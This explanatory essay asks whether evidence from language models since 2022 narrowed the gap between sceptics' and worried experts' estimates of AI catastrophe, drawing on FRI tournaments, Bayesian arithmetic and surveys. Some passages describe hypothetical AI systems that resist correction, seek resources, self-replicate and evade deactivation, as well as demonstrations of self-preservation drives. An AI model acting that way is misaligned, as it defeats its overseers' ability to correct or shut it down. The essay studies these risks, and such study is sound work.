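# Did evidence from large language models narrow the gap between argument-driven and base-rate estimates of AI risk?

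## Two ways of estimating AI risk, and the evidence that arrived after 2022

People who have thought hard about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about the chance that it will destroy humanity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, considers it effectively zero. The dispute predates today's AI systems, and for most of its history neither side had much to observe.

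In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, measured the disagreement in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October, the tournament brought specialists together with superforecasters, who have top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, above all about long-run threats from AI.

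A month after the tournament closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and four years of rapid progress followed. That progress could have narrowed the gap in forecasts of how fast AI will improve and how much it will change the world, or the gap in estimates of the risk of catastrophe. One gap could narrow without the other, since a person can shorten their timeline (a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability) by twenty years without changing their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

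### Chains of premises and base rates

An argument-driven forecaster is someone whose estimate of AI risk rests mainly on an explicit chain of reasoning about what advanced AI would do. A short version of the chain has four premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems that outperform people at most tasks and pursue goals over long periods.
2. Training shapes those goals only roughly, so some systems will have goals that nobody intended.
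3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources (AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence), so such a system will resist correction and compete with people.
4. People will lose that competition.

The forecaster gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies these probabilities to estimate the risk. Four premises at 80% each yield a risk of 41%, while four at 20% yield 0.16%, so a person can accept the form of the argument and still estimate a risk far below 1%.

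Base-rate reasoning, which forecasters also call taking the outside view, starts from how often comparable events have happened and adjusts only for concrete evidence. For AI, it might start from the fact that steam power, electricity and nuclear fission all transformed the world, but no new technology has yet killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe. The probability could still be above zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial after n trials without the event. That is about 2% with 50 comparable technologies and about 0.1% with 1,000, so the estimate depends mostly on which technologies count as comparable.

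In practice, people combine arguments and base rates. In April and May 2023, FRI held eight weeks of structured discussion between 11 people who worried about AI and 11 sceptics, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants drew on a historical precedent, in which the arrival of humans drove large mammals extinct on most continents. The sceptics multiplied probabilities, arguing that extinction needs many separate things to go wrong and that each is unlikely.

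One of the worried participants, under the pseudonym Teshi, attributed the difference to starting assumptions. Sceptics assume humanity will survive and list what must happen for it to die, while worried people assume failure and list what must happen for it to live. This choice greatly affects the estimate. If extinction requires four events, each with an even chance, the risk is 6%, but if survival requires four events, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 59%.

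### The disposition hypothesis

According to the disposition hypothesis, people have stable differences in how much they trust abstract argument, and these differences explain much of the disagreement about AI risk.

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt drew a related contrast in his 2022 essay series *More Is Different for AI*. In Field's account, researchers taking an "engineering" approach work upward from problems already seen in existing systems, while those taking a "philosophy" approach consider the limit of very advanced systems and tolerate thought experiments that look implausible today. Steinhardt was describing approaches to a research problem and did not claim that they were fixed traits.

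The findings of Rosenberg and colleagues come closer to the hypothesis. The worried group was more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone forecast. A sceptic called Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory." Wesley, from the worried group, replied in effect that reference classes are less useful for AI than for ordinary forecasting questions.

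FRI asked participants how they would respond if, by 2030, someone produced a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. The median worried participant would have cut their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not have changed theirs. The study counted human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, as an existential catastrophe. The disposition hypothesis predicts this difference, but experts chosen by the worried group were to judge whether the solution worked, so the answers also reflect how much each group trusts those experts.

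The team does not claim to know where the difference comes from, but suggests some mix of AI knowledge, professional training, personality and social incentives. The team's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), lists as an open question whether the two groups would also differ over theoretical arguments in other debates. Until someone answers that, "stable" is a conjecture. FRI picked the 22 participants because they disagreed about AI, so their disagreement cannot show that they would split the same way over another subject, such as monetary policy.

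There are rival explanations, and some have data behind them:

- **Unfamiliarity.** Field surveyed 111 AI experts and suggests that much scepticism reflects ignorance of the safety literature. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and it could easily run the other way, since people who already worry have more reason to read up. FRI's sceptics could also summarise the worried side's arguments well, and stayed sceptical.
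- **Beliefs about fragility.** In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, pointed out that XPT participants who saw high risk from AI tended to see high risk from nuclear weapons and pathogens too. They may simply think the world breaks easily, which is a belief about the world and has little to do with trust in long arguments.
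- **Different premises.** *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on AI debates from the Lex Fridman podcast, separates the two camps' positions into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises and looks for the points of conflict there.
- **Weak feedback.** Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for confirming evidence when no result will soon embarrass them. In the XPT the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

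These explanations can overlap. The disposition hypothesis stands out because it makes a fairly direct prediction about what happens when concrete evidence turns up.

### Why the years after 2022 look like a test

If the sceptics of 2022 were unconvinced because the case for AI risk was all theory, then systems that made parts of the theory observable should have raised their estimates. Argument-driven forecasters had already assumed that AI would become very capable, so the same systems should have changed their estimates less. The gap should therefore have narrowed mostly because the sceptics raised their estimates.

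The timing helps. The XPT collected its last forecasts in October 2022, so they make a nearly ideal "before" measurement. These are the main developments since:

- **November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger successor.
- **2024:** The first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before they answer.
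- **July 2025:** AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students.
- **2026:** AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, came into wide use.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.
- **November 2026:** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude.

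The last item makes it hard to argue that AI only looks clever. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checking programs. Forecasts whose dates have since passed can partly show how much any of this surprised either group.

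### Evidence of capability and evidence of danger

Everything on that list shows that AI can do difficult things, but most of it is weak evidence about whether AI would do great harm. ChatGPT and the Riemann proof support the first of the four premises, that companies will build systems that outperform people. The other three (unintended goals, resistance to correction, human defeat) remain about as well supported as before. Evidence of danger, such as a system evading shutdown outside the laboratory or an AI-caused disaster with many deaths, would bear on those three.

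FRI's sceptics drew this distinction before the evidence arrived. One question in the 2023 study was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize Problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on the Millennium list, as Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, so the event happened more than three years early. Rosenberg and colleagues had computed each question's "value of information", meaning how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate of the risk of catastrophe. For the median sceptic, this value was zero for the mathematics question and for questions about AI's skill at coding and forecasting. The worried group expected to learn only a little more from them.

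The sceptics responded differently to questions about danger. If METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body concluded by 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild", the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If an AI swung a democratic election on its own initiative, the estimate would rise to 1.5%. Either increase would be at least tenfold but would still leave the sceptics far below the worried group's 20–25%.

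Not every alarming result would have counted, though. FRI also asked about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing convergent sub-goals such as self-preservation, and the median participant on each side gave that question a value of zero. One objection was that such demonstrations are easy to produce. A sceptic called James was unimpressed even by METR's finding, because the abilities might be present "only barely" and their discovery would probably push people to strengthen safeguards.

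A base-rate reasoner could see a machine prove the Riemann hypothesis, agree that AI has become extremely capable, and keep the same estimate of the risk of catastrophe without being inconsistent. Williams discusses whether such a proof would be a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and the median sceptic of 2023 had in effect answered that it would not.

There is reason to doubt that answer, however. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90% that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, against 88% in the worried group. Much of their reassurance came from when they expected very capable AI to arrive. James said that the risk would look substantially different for the 22nd century or later, partly because such AI would take so long to build. If that was the reasoning, capability that arrives decades early should raise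 the estimate for 2100 even when nothing about it looks dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with a stated value of zero.

The answer may have been hasty, since participants spent no more than ten minutes on the mathematics question. They also considered each development on its own. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody has good data on whether people can predict their own changes of mind, and that beliefs could shift greatly if several of these developments happened. Forecasters' actual responses after 2023 are therefore better evidence than the responses they predicted.

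### Who stands in for each side

Almost all studies sort people by job or track record rather than by how they reason. Readers then treat "superforecasters" as the base-rate side and "experts" as the argument-driven side. Both are rough proxies, and the second is much rougher.

Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy, whatever method they use. Many rely on base rates, because base rates work well on the questions that tournaments ask. Their record also comes from short horizons. Rosenberg and colleagues cite tournament data in which the average question stayed open for 214 days, and they say there is no evidence that anyone forecasts technological change well over many decades. The sceptics in their study were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, whom FRI had chosen for their low estimates, so the group represents sceptics better than superforecasters in general would.

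The term "domain expert" covers at least two very different populations. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT's experts were a convenience sample, younger than the word "expert" suggests and with more ties to effective altruism, a movement where arguments about AI risk circulate widely. Many of them had probably encountered the chain of premises and taken it seriously. The worried participants of 2023 fit this description even better, because FRI found them through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

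Large surveys of AI researchers reach a different group. Field mostly surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten of those invited replied. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name; among academics, the figure was 70%. A third were at most slightly familiar with the alignment problem. Asked on a five-point scale whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57 (clear disagreement) and industry staff 3.57 (mild agreement), but safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample. An average over such a group mostly reflects the views of people who have never worked through the argument and who might or might not accept it if they did.

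The cost of using proxies is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose everyone is one kind of reasoner or the other. Let p be the share of base-rate reasoners among superforecasters and q their share among experts. If new evidence raises base-rate reasoners' estimates by B on average and argument-driven forecasters' by A, the difference between the two groups' average movements is

(p − q) × (B − A).

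With p at 80% and q at 50%, the measured difference between superforecasters and experts is only 30% of the true difference between the two kinds of reasoner. If q equals p, which is plausible for a broad sample of AI researchers, the measured difference is zero, however strong the underlying effect. Much of the evidence gathered since 2022 compares groups of this kind, so failing to find that superforecasters changed their estimates more than experts did is only weak evidence against the disposition hypothesis.

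## What each explanation predicts, and how to measure a narrowing gap

Whether new evidence should have brought the two sides together depends on how far each side should have moved. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives an exact answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Then:

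new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

At the end of the 2023 discussions, the worried group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. Suppose two people hold these estimates and both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. The worried person's odds rise from 0.25 to 1.25, a probability of 56%. The sceptic's odds rise from 0.0012 to 0.006, a probability of about 0.6%. Although both multiplied their odds by the same factor, the gap between their estimates grew from about 20 percentage points to about 55.

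On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition. Each person's log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) rise by the same 1.6, so the gap between them stays at 5.3. Evidence can narrow that gap only if the two people give it different likelihood ratios. For the sceptic to reach 20% while the worried person stayed at 20%, the sceptic would have to give the evidence a ratio of about 208 and the worried person a ratio of 1.

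Two people can give different ratios without either making a mistake, because they imagine different futures. A worried forecaster who expected strong AI soon would have thought AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 mathematical olympiad likely whether or not a catastrophe follows, so the ratio is close to 1. A sceptic may have expected AI that good to take decades, and may think that AI came early in most of the few futures with a catastrophe by 2100. If this sceptic gave the medal a 60% chance in the futures with a catastrophe and a 10% chance in the others, the ratio is 6, and the sceptic's estimate of the risk rises from 0.12% to about 0.7%.

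The disposition hypothesis gives another reason to expect a high ratio. A base-rate reasoner distrusts long arguments because so many contain an unnoticed flaw. When the first premise of such an argument comes true, the reasoner learns something about AI and also about how far to trust that argument.

### When holding steady is rational

Evidence can raise an estimate only as far as it came as a surprise. Write H for the catastrophe and E for the evidence. The probability of H after seeing E is:

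P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

A person who gave E a 90% chance in advance can therefore raise their estimate by a factor of at most 1.11, which takes 20% to 22%, while a person who gave E a 5% chance could raise theirs by a factor of up to 20. So an argument-driven forecaster who barely changed their estimate after 2022 may have responded correctly if they had expected the progress that came, which their dated forecasts can confirm or refute. A sceptic who did not expect the olympiad medal also has no reason to change their estimate if they think the medal was equally likely in futures with and without a catastrophe.

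Years without an AI disaster are weak evidence too. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares two theories about the war in Ukraine. The first is that each new type of weapon the West sends carries a 2% chance that Vladimir Putin launches a tactical nuclear weapon, and the second is that the chance is zero. Someone who starts evenly divided and then sees three new types sent without a nuclear strike should still give the first theory 48.5%. The same reasoning applies to a forecaster who gives 20% to the theory that AI is dangerous and thinks that, if it is, each major release has a 2% chance of causing an obvious disaster. Three releases without such a disaster lower the 20% to 19%, and twenty lower it to 14%.

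All this assumes that argument-driven forecasters had fully absorbed their own argument. Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, doubted that he had. In the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he recalls that he expected language models to improve fast, but when he tried the newest ones, "some part of me was still surprised". If that reaction is common, seeing new systems firsthand would raise argument-driven forecasters' estimates too, for reasons that have little to do with new information.

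### Expecting to become more worried

A rule called conservation of expected evidence limits how far people can expect their own minds to change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, derives it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* from an identity of probability theory:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is today's estimate, and the right side is the average of the two estimates the person might hold after looking, weighted by the chance of each. Since the two sides are equal, nobody can coherently expect their estimate to be higher, on average, next year than it is now.

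For example, in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that the sceptics of 2023 saw only about a 1% chance of the METR finding on self-replicating AI, and that it would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If one person held all these figures, reaching 2030 without the finding should lower their estimate from 0.1% to 0.09%.

The rule is about the average change, and people can often predict which direction is most likely. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They will almost certainly become slightly more confident, but a 1% chance that their confidence will fall to zero balances the gain. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the people on board, so their risk of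 death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign along the way will say so. Most likely they will see no sign and their risk will rise to 10%, even though they will probably live.

Many sceptics about AI risk were in a similar position, since they thought powerful AI was likely and catastrophe unlikely. They could expect their estimates to rise only slightly as the AI arrived. For someone with the median sceptic's forecasts (a 90% chance of such AI by 2100 and a 0.12% risk of catastrophe), becoming certain that the AI is coming could raise the estimated risk to no more than 0.13%. Any larger rise has to come from AI that arrives sooner or looks more dangerous than they expected.

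Carlsmith also states a general limit: a person should see at most a 1/x chance that their estimate will ever grow x-fold. Someone whose estimate is 0.12% should therefore see at most a 12% chance of it ever reaching 1% and a 0.6% chance of it ever reaching 20%. This is a problem for anyone who planned to start worrying once AI became impressive, or once respected experts worried, and who thought that was fairly likely to happen. If someone thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening and would raise their estimate to 1%, their estimate should already be at least 0.1%.

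Carlsmith's own estimate failed this test. In an earlier report, he had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%, which implies a risk of about 8% once such AI exists. He expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when he faced such AI, and concluded that 5% had been too low.

The inference is weaker for groups. If a hundred sceptics all raised their estimates after ChatGPT, they were reacting to the same surprise, so their changes count as roughly one observation, which may reflect bad luck rather than bad reasoning. Rises year after year are stronger evidence of bad reasoning, because each year's estimate should already include what the forecaster expects to happen the next year.

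The rule also limits only what people can expect of their own estimates. A worried forecaster who thinks the sceptics are wrong should expect the evidence to raise the sceptics' estimates, while the sceptics should expect it to lower the worried forecaster's. Both sides could therefore have predicted in 2022 that the gap in percentage points would shrink, with each expecting the other side to move.

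### Points, ratios and log odds

In the XPT, the median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If the experts' median later rose to 4% and the superforecasters' to 1.14%, the gap would widen from 2.62 to 2.86 percentage points. The ratio between the medians would fall from 7.9 to 3.5, because the superforecasters' estimate would have tripled while the experts' rose by a third.

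The table compares this case with three others, all starting from the 2023 medians of 20% and 0.12%.

| What happens | Estimates afterwards | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides see evidence of danger with a likelihood ratio of 5 | 56% and 0.6% | 19.9 → 55.0 | 167 → 93 | 5.3 → 5.3 |
| Both sides see equally strong reassuring evidence (ratio 1/5) | 4.8% and 0.024% | 19.9 → 4.7 | 167 → 198 | 5.3 → 5.3 |
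| The worried side gives the evidence a ratio of 2, the sceptics 10 | 33% and 1.2% | 19.9 → 32.1 | 167 → 28 | 5.3 → 3.7 |
| XPT medians move from 3% and 0.38% | 4% and 1.14% | 2.62 → 2.86 | 7.9 → 3.5 | 2.1 → 1.3 |

The third row is constructed so that the disposition hypothesis is true, with the sceptics responding far more strongly than the worried side, but the gap still widens by twelve points. In the second row, good news about AI makes the two sides appear to agree much more when the gap is measured in points, although they are no closer in how they read evidence. Log odds are the right measure for testing explanations of the disagreement. The ratio of the two estimates is a fair substitute when both are small, as in the XPT, but it misleads once one of them is large. Points still matter in practice, because a government deciding how much to spend on prevention cares about the probability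 itself.

Log odds magnify noise near zero. A sceptic who writes 0.1% one year and 0.5% the next has moved by 1.6 in log odds, as much as a worried person who goes from 20% to 56%, but the sceptic may only have rounded differently. Karger said in the 2024 interview that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events properly.

A single number may also make it hard to tell what people disagree about. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that has a star on one face you can see and may have stars on three others you can't. You could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and 4/6 if asked whether one could. Two forecasters who agree completely about AI might likewise give different figures if one counts only what the evidence establishes and the other counts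 everything it doesn't rule out.

If a study surveys a new sample each time, its median can shift because different people replied. Asking the same people twice avoids this, but it creates another problem when researchers recruited those people for their extreme views, as FRI did in 2023. Extreme answers are partly due to chance, so the high and low groups will both tend to answer slightly closer to the middle in a second round, even if nothing has happened in between.

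### What would move each side

A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this disposition "conservative epistemology", meaning doubt that abstract argument can support strong conclusions when there is little directly relevant data. The commenter treats it as a matter of degree, with hard-nosed laboratory scientists near one end. People with this disposition should respond when data arrive. But a commenter on FRI's summary explains the same behaviour differently. People who predict a break with history have to argue for it in steps, while people who predict continuity can point to the record, so the worried side may make long arguments because of the position it is defending and not because it likes theory. If so, the two sides might swap styles on a question where precedent favours the alarming answer.

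People who reason well could also keep disagreeing because they hold different background theories of how the world works. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people cannot disagree if they start from identical probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates. FRI's participants studied each other's forecasts for eight weeks and still disagreed, so at least one of those conditions must have failed. The obvious explanation is that they started from different probabilities.

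Some of the differences are more about institutions than about AI itself. In the same interview, Karger said that the sceptics saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of coordinated decisions or prohibitive costs. The worried group put the chance at 4%. He would like to ask both sides how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, since their answers might predict their views on AI. People who differ in this way can learn from better language models when their theories will be tested, but very little about which theory is right.

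**Familiarity with the safety literature** is the subject of a survey by Field. The 111 respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, then how much they agreed with nine statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Each then read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three warned about AI or other new technologies. The fourth, a WIRED article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction, served as a baseline.

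The answers formed two clusters, which Field labels "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought they could switch off a misbehaving AI also tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own and that others overstate the risks. Respondents who knew the literature tended towards the second cluster. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought that switching off would always work, compared with 41% of the rest. The difference was smaller for instrumental convergence, where 29% of those familiar with the idea expected future AI to be just a tool, compared with 41% of the rest.

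Some of the survey's results fit poorly with Field's view that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. About half of the respondents (51%) expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although most did not know the technical term for the idea, so not knowing the term is weak evidence that someone hasn't considered it. The few safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited through a single fellowship programme, knew the terms and were the most worried, so they alone could account for part of the correlation between familiarity and worry.

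The reading test should have been the best evidence, but it found only slight shifts towards concern, none statistically significant. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews. But only 87 people reached the test, about 22 per text, and they spent less than five minutes reading, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

A longer exposure did change people's estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of an hour-long event at Harvard where Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. The study matched the before and after answers of 89 people. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described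 experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

That pattern fits the familiarity explanation. However, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates before the event as people who did not, which does not fit it. The audience had also chosen to attend, their median estimate was around 50% before anyone spoke, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

People can also come to the literature because they are already worried. This form of selection overlaps with **social identity**, since people whom the arguments persuade take jobs in AI safety, make friends there and become the people a tournament recruits as experts. FRI found that the question most likely to change the worried group's minds was whether alignment researchers would change theirs. For the sceptics, it was whether the XPT's superforecasters would come to put the risk of extinction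 at 5% or more. Each group gave much less weight to the other's experts. This does not prove tribalism, because following well-informed peers can be reasonable, but it implies that each group's opinions should change little until its respected members change theirs, and then shift together.

Simple stubbornness, as an explanation, needs a baseline for how much people usually change their minds, because they seldom do so completely. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents. About 34% described some change in either side's beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. There is also little reason to assume that one camp is more stubborn than the other. In politics, where psychologists have long debated whether conservatives are more rigid, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*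 (2026) found only very small and inconsistent links between ideology and how people update their beliefs.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts for the years after 2022. The last column marks the overlaps.

| Explanation | Base-rate reasoners' timelines | Argument-driven forecasters' timelines | Base-rate reasoners' risk estimates | Argument-driven forecasters' risk estimates | Same prediction as |
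|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition hypothesis | Shorten a lot | Shorten a little | Rise, mostly after evidence of danger | Hardly move | Familiarity, if sceptics' risk estimates rise; background theories, if the evidence is only about capability |
| Background theories | Shorten as far as progress surprised them | Shorten as far as progress surprised them | Hardly move | Hardly move | Stubbornness, on risk |
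| Familiarity | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Rise among people new to the arguments | Hardly move | Disposition hypothesis, on risk |
| Selection and social identity | Move when peers move | Move when peers move | Hold, then move as a block | Hold, then move as a block | Stubbornness, until peers move |
| Stubbornness | Hardly move | Hardly move | Hardly move | Hardly move | Background theories, on risk |

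All five explanations are consistent with argument-driven forecasters keeping their risk estimates where they were, so that result favours none of them. The sceptics' behaviour is more informative. If their risk estimates rose, that is consistent with both the disposition hypothesis and the familiarity explanation, but familiarity cannot explain a rise among FRI's 2023 sceptics, who had already spent a median of 80 hours on the project. If their risk estimates stayed flat, their timelines show whether they ignored the evidence altogether, as stubborn people would, or accepted it but denied that it bears on catastrophe.

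The second pattern, shorter timelines with unchanged risk, is the hardest to interpret. The hypothesis that the two sides hold different background theories predicts it directly. The disposition hypothesis can accommodate it too, because a base-rate reasoner has now seen proof of capability but is still waiting for proof of danger. To tell the two hypotheses apart, researchers would need sceptics' estimates from before and after a clear real-world demonstration of danger, or a comparison of how the same people reason about a subject other than AI.

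## Experiments in which the two sides debated, 2022 and 2023

Between June 2022 and May 2023, three projects tested whether good arguments could change the minds of sceptics who had seen no demonstration of danger. FRI ran two, in which sceptics and worried experts debated each other. In the third, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to put a probability on every premise of a published argument for AI risk.

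### The tournament of 2022

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, which does not work when the outcome won't be known until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring in the XPT for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and the people whose predictions of others' forecasts were most accurate scored highest. FRI also offered monetary prizes for good written rationales.

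The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts revised their forecasts and rationales over four stages as they worked with teams of other forecasters. They submitted the last forecasts on 31 October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with FRI, gives the medians below. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

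| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These forecasts are the baseline for any later survey that repeats the questions. The two groups' estimates of catastrophe were 0.34 percentage points apart for 2030 and 9.9 points apart for 2100, but the experts' estimate was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and only 5.6 times for 2100. For extinction, the ratio fell from 200 to 8. Forecasts this close to zero are noisy, but one would expect the ratio to fall if the two sides disagree partly about when AI will become dangerous.

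The superforecasters took AI risk seriously. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. When FRI asked participants to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run. The experts who best predicted other people's answers gave much lower estimates themselves, with medians of 3% for catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction by 2100. That could be a sign of better judgement, but there were only five of them. The superforecasters' lead in reciprocal scoring came from predicting fellow superforecasters,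 a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years.

After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. It defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, or that changes the world as profoundly. This was the closest FRI came to asking people in advance how they would respond to rapid progress. With the assumption, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The experts' median was still about 6 times the superforecasters', down from about 9 times, so most of their disagreement seems to be about what happens once AGI exists.

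The comparison is flawed, however, because the tournament question covered only extinction from AI, while the follow-up asked about human extinction without naming a cause. The superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so one who took the follow-up literally could have answered 1% while thinking that AGI adds no risk. The experts' answers also varied with the condition in the question. When FRI replaced AGI with a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, the experts' median was 3% instead of 6%, while the superforecasters stayed at 1%.

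### Who took part and how much they argued

The experts were an unusual group. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that, according to the full results, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19%. One reader suggested that months of debating existential risk with strangers mostly attract people who are open to strange ideas, and that such people also accept arguments for AI risk more readily.

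FRI warned that the experts were not representative of their fields. This probably makes them a better stand-in for argument-driven forecasters, but it complicates comparisons with later surveys. If a new survey recruits experts more widely, their median will probably be below 12% even if nobody has changed their mind, and the gap will appear to have narrowed.

Uneven engagement is a more serious problem for the claim that argument failed. Several participants described the debate as thin. One said that feedback on their notes often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that their team was "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls. FRI's announcement had stressed that even among the most active participants, few changed their minds, but they too had only the comment threads.

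It is also unclear how literally to take the lowest estimates. In a separate survey of the public, FRI got estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when it asked for odds instead of percentages. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a thousandfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates for 2100 if it affected only one group.

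### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

FRI designed the adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023 partly to answer the complaint about engagement. It chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales. It also chose worried participants whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argues that AI could make this century decisive. Most of them also questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

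Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried participants 31, so the study tests whether argument can move sceptics better than it tests the reverse. Rosenberg and colleagues give these estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100:

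| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Worried, start | Worried, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
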